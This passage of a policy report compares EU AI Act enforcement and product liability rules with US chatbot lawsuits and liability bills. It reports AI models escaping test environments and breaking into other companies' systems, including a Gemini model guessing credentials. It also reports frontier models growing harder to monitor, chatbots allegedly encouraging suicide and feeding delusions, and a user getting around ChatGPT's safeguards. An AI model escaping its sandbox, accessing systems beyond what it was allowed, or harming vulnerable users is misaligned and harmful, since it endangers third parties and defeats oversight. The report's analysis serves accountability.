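According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Another question, about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, does not depend on any incident.

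The requests had produced no public findings by early December. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. In September another spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

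The EU's event trigger has had mixed results. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, although the complaint that Brussels learned of it from a blog post suggests that the notice was not early. But the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an accident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages (Soares, 2026, in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Rewording the rule would not fix that failure, because the duty to report already existed.

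### Can the Office act on a test?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes its test environment. The summer's break-ins all happened during tests, so the companies could invoke the Act's research exemption. Google added another case on 18 September. Soares reports that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test by guessing credentials it treated as part of the exercise.

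The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, is less sure. He describes the Act as product legislation, built on the idea of placing something on the market, and sees no consensus on how the Office's powers apply to a model still in testing. Recalling a model would certainly achieve little if no customer had it.

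Even so, the Commission may not need to win this argument. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. If a company sells a model and then finds during a test that the model can break into other firms, the test is evidence about the product on sale. Even if the exemption covers the test, the Commission could ask why the company's risk assessment had missed the danger. This approach would not work for a prototype unrelated to any released model.

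Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out a different weakness. A provider can answer a complaint about one model by saying it has shut that model down and now uses another. He proposes that regulators check whether companies keep their Code of Practice commitments and tell them what they might have to do if they don't, such as cutting a model's internet access until they fix the problem. Because providers can switch models this way, there is good reason to direct enforcement at companies instead of individual models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend.

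In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several advocacy groups ask the Commission to be ready to go as far as fines and withdrawal. They also want the EU to be able to check providers' claims, including about compute, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and outsiders can check whether they do. In February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

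OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, a first for the company. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring, at that level, safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. It said OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy, but it had no definitive test for it and relied on proxies. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

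The Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument about what OpenAI should have done, because OpenAI could have published a clearer version of the sentence before the release. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law. A court might accept a reasonable reading of an unclear sentence, particularly if OpenAI could show that its staff had always read it that way.

Letting companies write their own frameworks gives them an incentive to be vague, because violations of a precise framework are easy to prove, whereas a company can usually find a reading of a vague one that fits what it did.

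The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can. It also had to rely on OpenAI's public documents, while the AI Office could have demanded the internal test results.

### Europe's liability rules

Liability law applies after harm has occurred, and in September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives to adapt it to AI. Only one was adopted. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped claimants who had to prove that a company was at fault. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced an AI system's output, and that the output had caused the damage, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. That link is the hardest to prove when nobody can explain how a model reached its answer.

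In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore stay under the national laws of 27 countries. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, complained that large technology companies would benefit from the uncertainty.

The other proposal became the Product Liability Directive of 2024. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive expressly treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

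Liability is strict, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the court can take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The court makes some presumptions in her favour, which the company can rebut:

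- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that they are likely.

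Suppose a woman with diabetes follows the advice of an AI health app, takes the wrong dose of insulin and ends up in hospital. She first has to make her claim plausible, perhaps with the saved conversation and her medical records. The court can then order the company to disclose its test results and logs, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company withholds them, the court presumes the app was defective. If the company discloses thousands of pages that her expert cannot understand, she can still win by showing that a defect probably caused her injury.

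Under the presumption about safety rules, ex ante rules can strengthen a later lawsuit. A company that broke the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems might have to prove that its product was not defective. However, the Omnibus has postponed those requirements to December 2027 at the earliest, so claimants will have fewer rules to rely on during the directive's first year.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring system could not have used it either, because discrimination and purely financial loss do not count by themselves. The withdrawn directive would have helped with some of those claims.

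The directive is also unclear about bad advice. Its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice, applying the old directive, held that a newspaper was not liable as a producer for a column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The health app's maker could argue that its advice is information in the same sense. The patient would reply that the column was fixed text, while the app is software that calculated a dose for her. Her argument is stronger, but a general chatbot answering a general question would be closer to the newspaper.

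A company also escapes liability if it never placed the product on the market, which would probably protect a laboratory whose unreleased prototype injured someone. Gori discusses a related defence, that the product left the manufacturer's control against the manufacturer's will. He doubts that saying "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough when an AI system escapes, and asks whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

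### Chatbot lawsuits in the United States

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October. The companies asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words as speech.

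In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. The claims against Google also survived, partly because it had allegedly supplied a component. To win, Garcia would still have had to prove that a defect caused her son's death.

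No jury heard that question because Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. The case produced one influential trial-court opinion, which does not bind other courts, but no finding about how the product worked.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had killed himself that April, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his thoughts of suicide and discouraged him from telling his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility. It answered that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

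Causation will be hard to prove in lawsuits over suicides. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act rather than the legal result of an earlier wrong, though they make exceptions. The families have better evidence than most plaintiffs because the conversations are preserved in full. But the transcripts can include warnings and offers of help, so both sides may quote them.

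Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three from people who said ChatGPT had caused them severe psychological harm. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and himself after conversations with ChatGPT that, the estate alleges, fed his paranoid delusions. She was not a user and had never accepted any terms of service, so the companies cannot blame her for misusing the product.

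In March 2026 the family of a girl wounded in the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI for not warning the police about the attacker's account. Gomez and colleagues excluded the shooting under their incident criteria, which tested whether AI had caused it, but a court can also consider whether a company that knew of a danger should have acted on it.

Lawsuits have also reached at least one standing condition. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software, and every employer rejected him. He sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed his age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. A collective case can combine rejections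 that few people would sue over individually. Mobley still has to prove his case, which took more than two years to reach this stage.

### Bills that would change who pays

California passed two laws in October 2025 that help people who sue. One of them, AB 316, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system acted autonomously. This could matter a good deal when an agent does something nobody told it to do. Companies can still use other defences, such as arguing that the system did not cause the harm.

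SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This duty depends on what the product is, and it produces a regular count that a rule triggered by distinct events cannot provide.

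Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and give the federal government, state attorneys general and injured people a federal right to sue over defective ones. A Rhode Island bill would go further by making developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the system.

Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield a developer from lawsuits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used its system with a client. This protection would apply only if the developer had published how the model worked and its limits, and it would not cover recklessness. The White House's proposed national framework of March 2026 would stop states from penalising developers for unlawful acts that other people commit with their models.

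Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in spring 2026, would protect developers from liability for the largest harms, including at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Small companies could not pay for such a disaster anyway, so the bill would mainly remove an incentive for rich developers to prevent one.

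California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, links liability to a voluntary audit of a developer's model by a state-approved private body. The first version, in 2025, would have given developers of certified models strong legal protection against suits for injury or property damage. Under the later approach, a court can weigh the audit along with other evidence.

The change removes the plan's worst danger. If certification had guaranteed a win in court, companies would have sought the most lenient auditor, and victims would have gone uncompensated when that auditor made mistakes. As evidence, a certificate from a careless auditor is worth less than one from a rigorous auditor. But the weaker reward also gives companies less reason to volunteer. An audit could still reduce the legal uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues studied if a developer can learn from it roughly what care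 a court will expect. It would not help with developers that never ask for one, or with harms too large for a developer to pay for.

### Comparing the two records

The AI Office moved quickly once it could, sending its first requests 22 days after its powers began. The year's delay before that was a political choice and not a feature of structure triggers. Lawsuits start at the speed of the victim's lawyers and finish much later:

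| What happened | First formal step | What had followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | Lawsuit, October 2024 | Ruling in May 2025; settlement in January 2026 |
| Adam Raine's death, April 2025 | Lawsuit, August 2025 | OpenAI's defence in November 2025 |
| Release of GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Public complaint within days | OpenAI's denial |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Binding EU requests to OpenAI by October 2026 | EU still assessing the replies in December 2026 |

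Companies sometimes changed their products before a court ordered them to. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits were probably one reason, but the companies were also under pressure from the press, legislators and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. It can demand such information for a study without alleging that anyone broke the law. This power is similar to the AI Office's power to request information, but it does not come from an AI law.

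The AI Office has probably collected more information than any private plaintiff, but outsiders know the topics of its questions and very little about the answers. The chatbot suits put conversations and the count of flagged messages on the public record, although Character.AI settled before a trial could expose much of its internal evidence. California's attorney general obtained the figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI and published it because he was suing. So far, the public has learned the most when an official had both the power to ask questions and a reason to publish the answers.

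The EU's requests have concerned model theft, escaped agents, outside testing and copyright, while the American suits have mostly concerned an identifiable person who died or fell ill after long conversations with a chatbot. Families could sue because they knew which company to blame and had the transcripts. Mobley had no injury that a doctor could record and could not see how the software had ranked him, and other applicants could join his case only with a court's permission.
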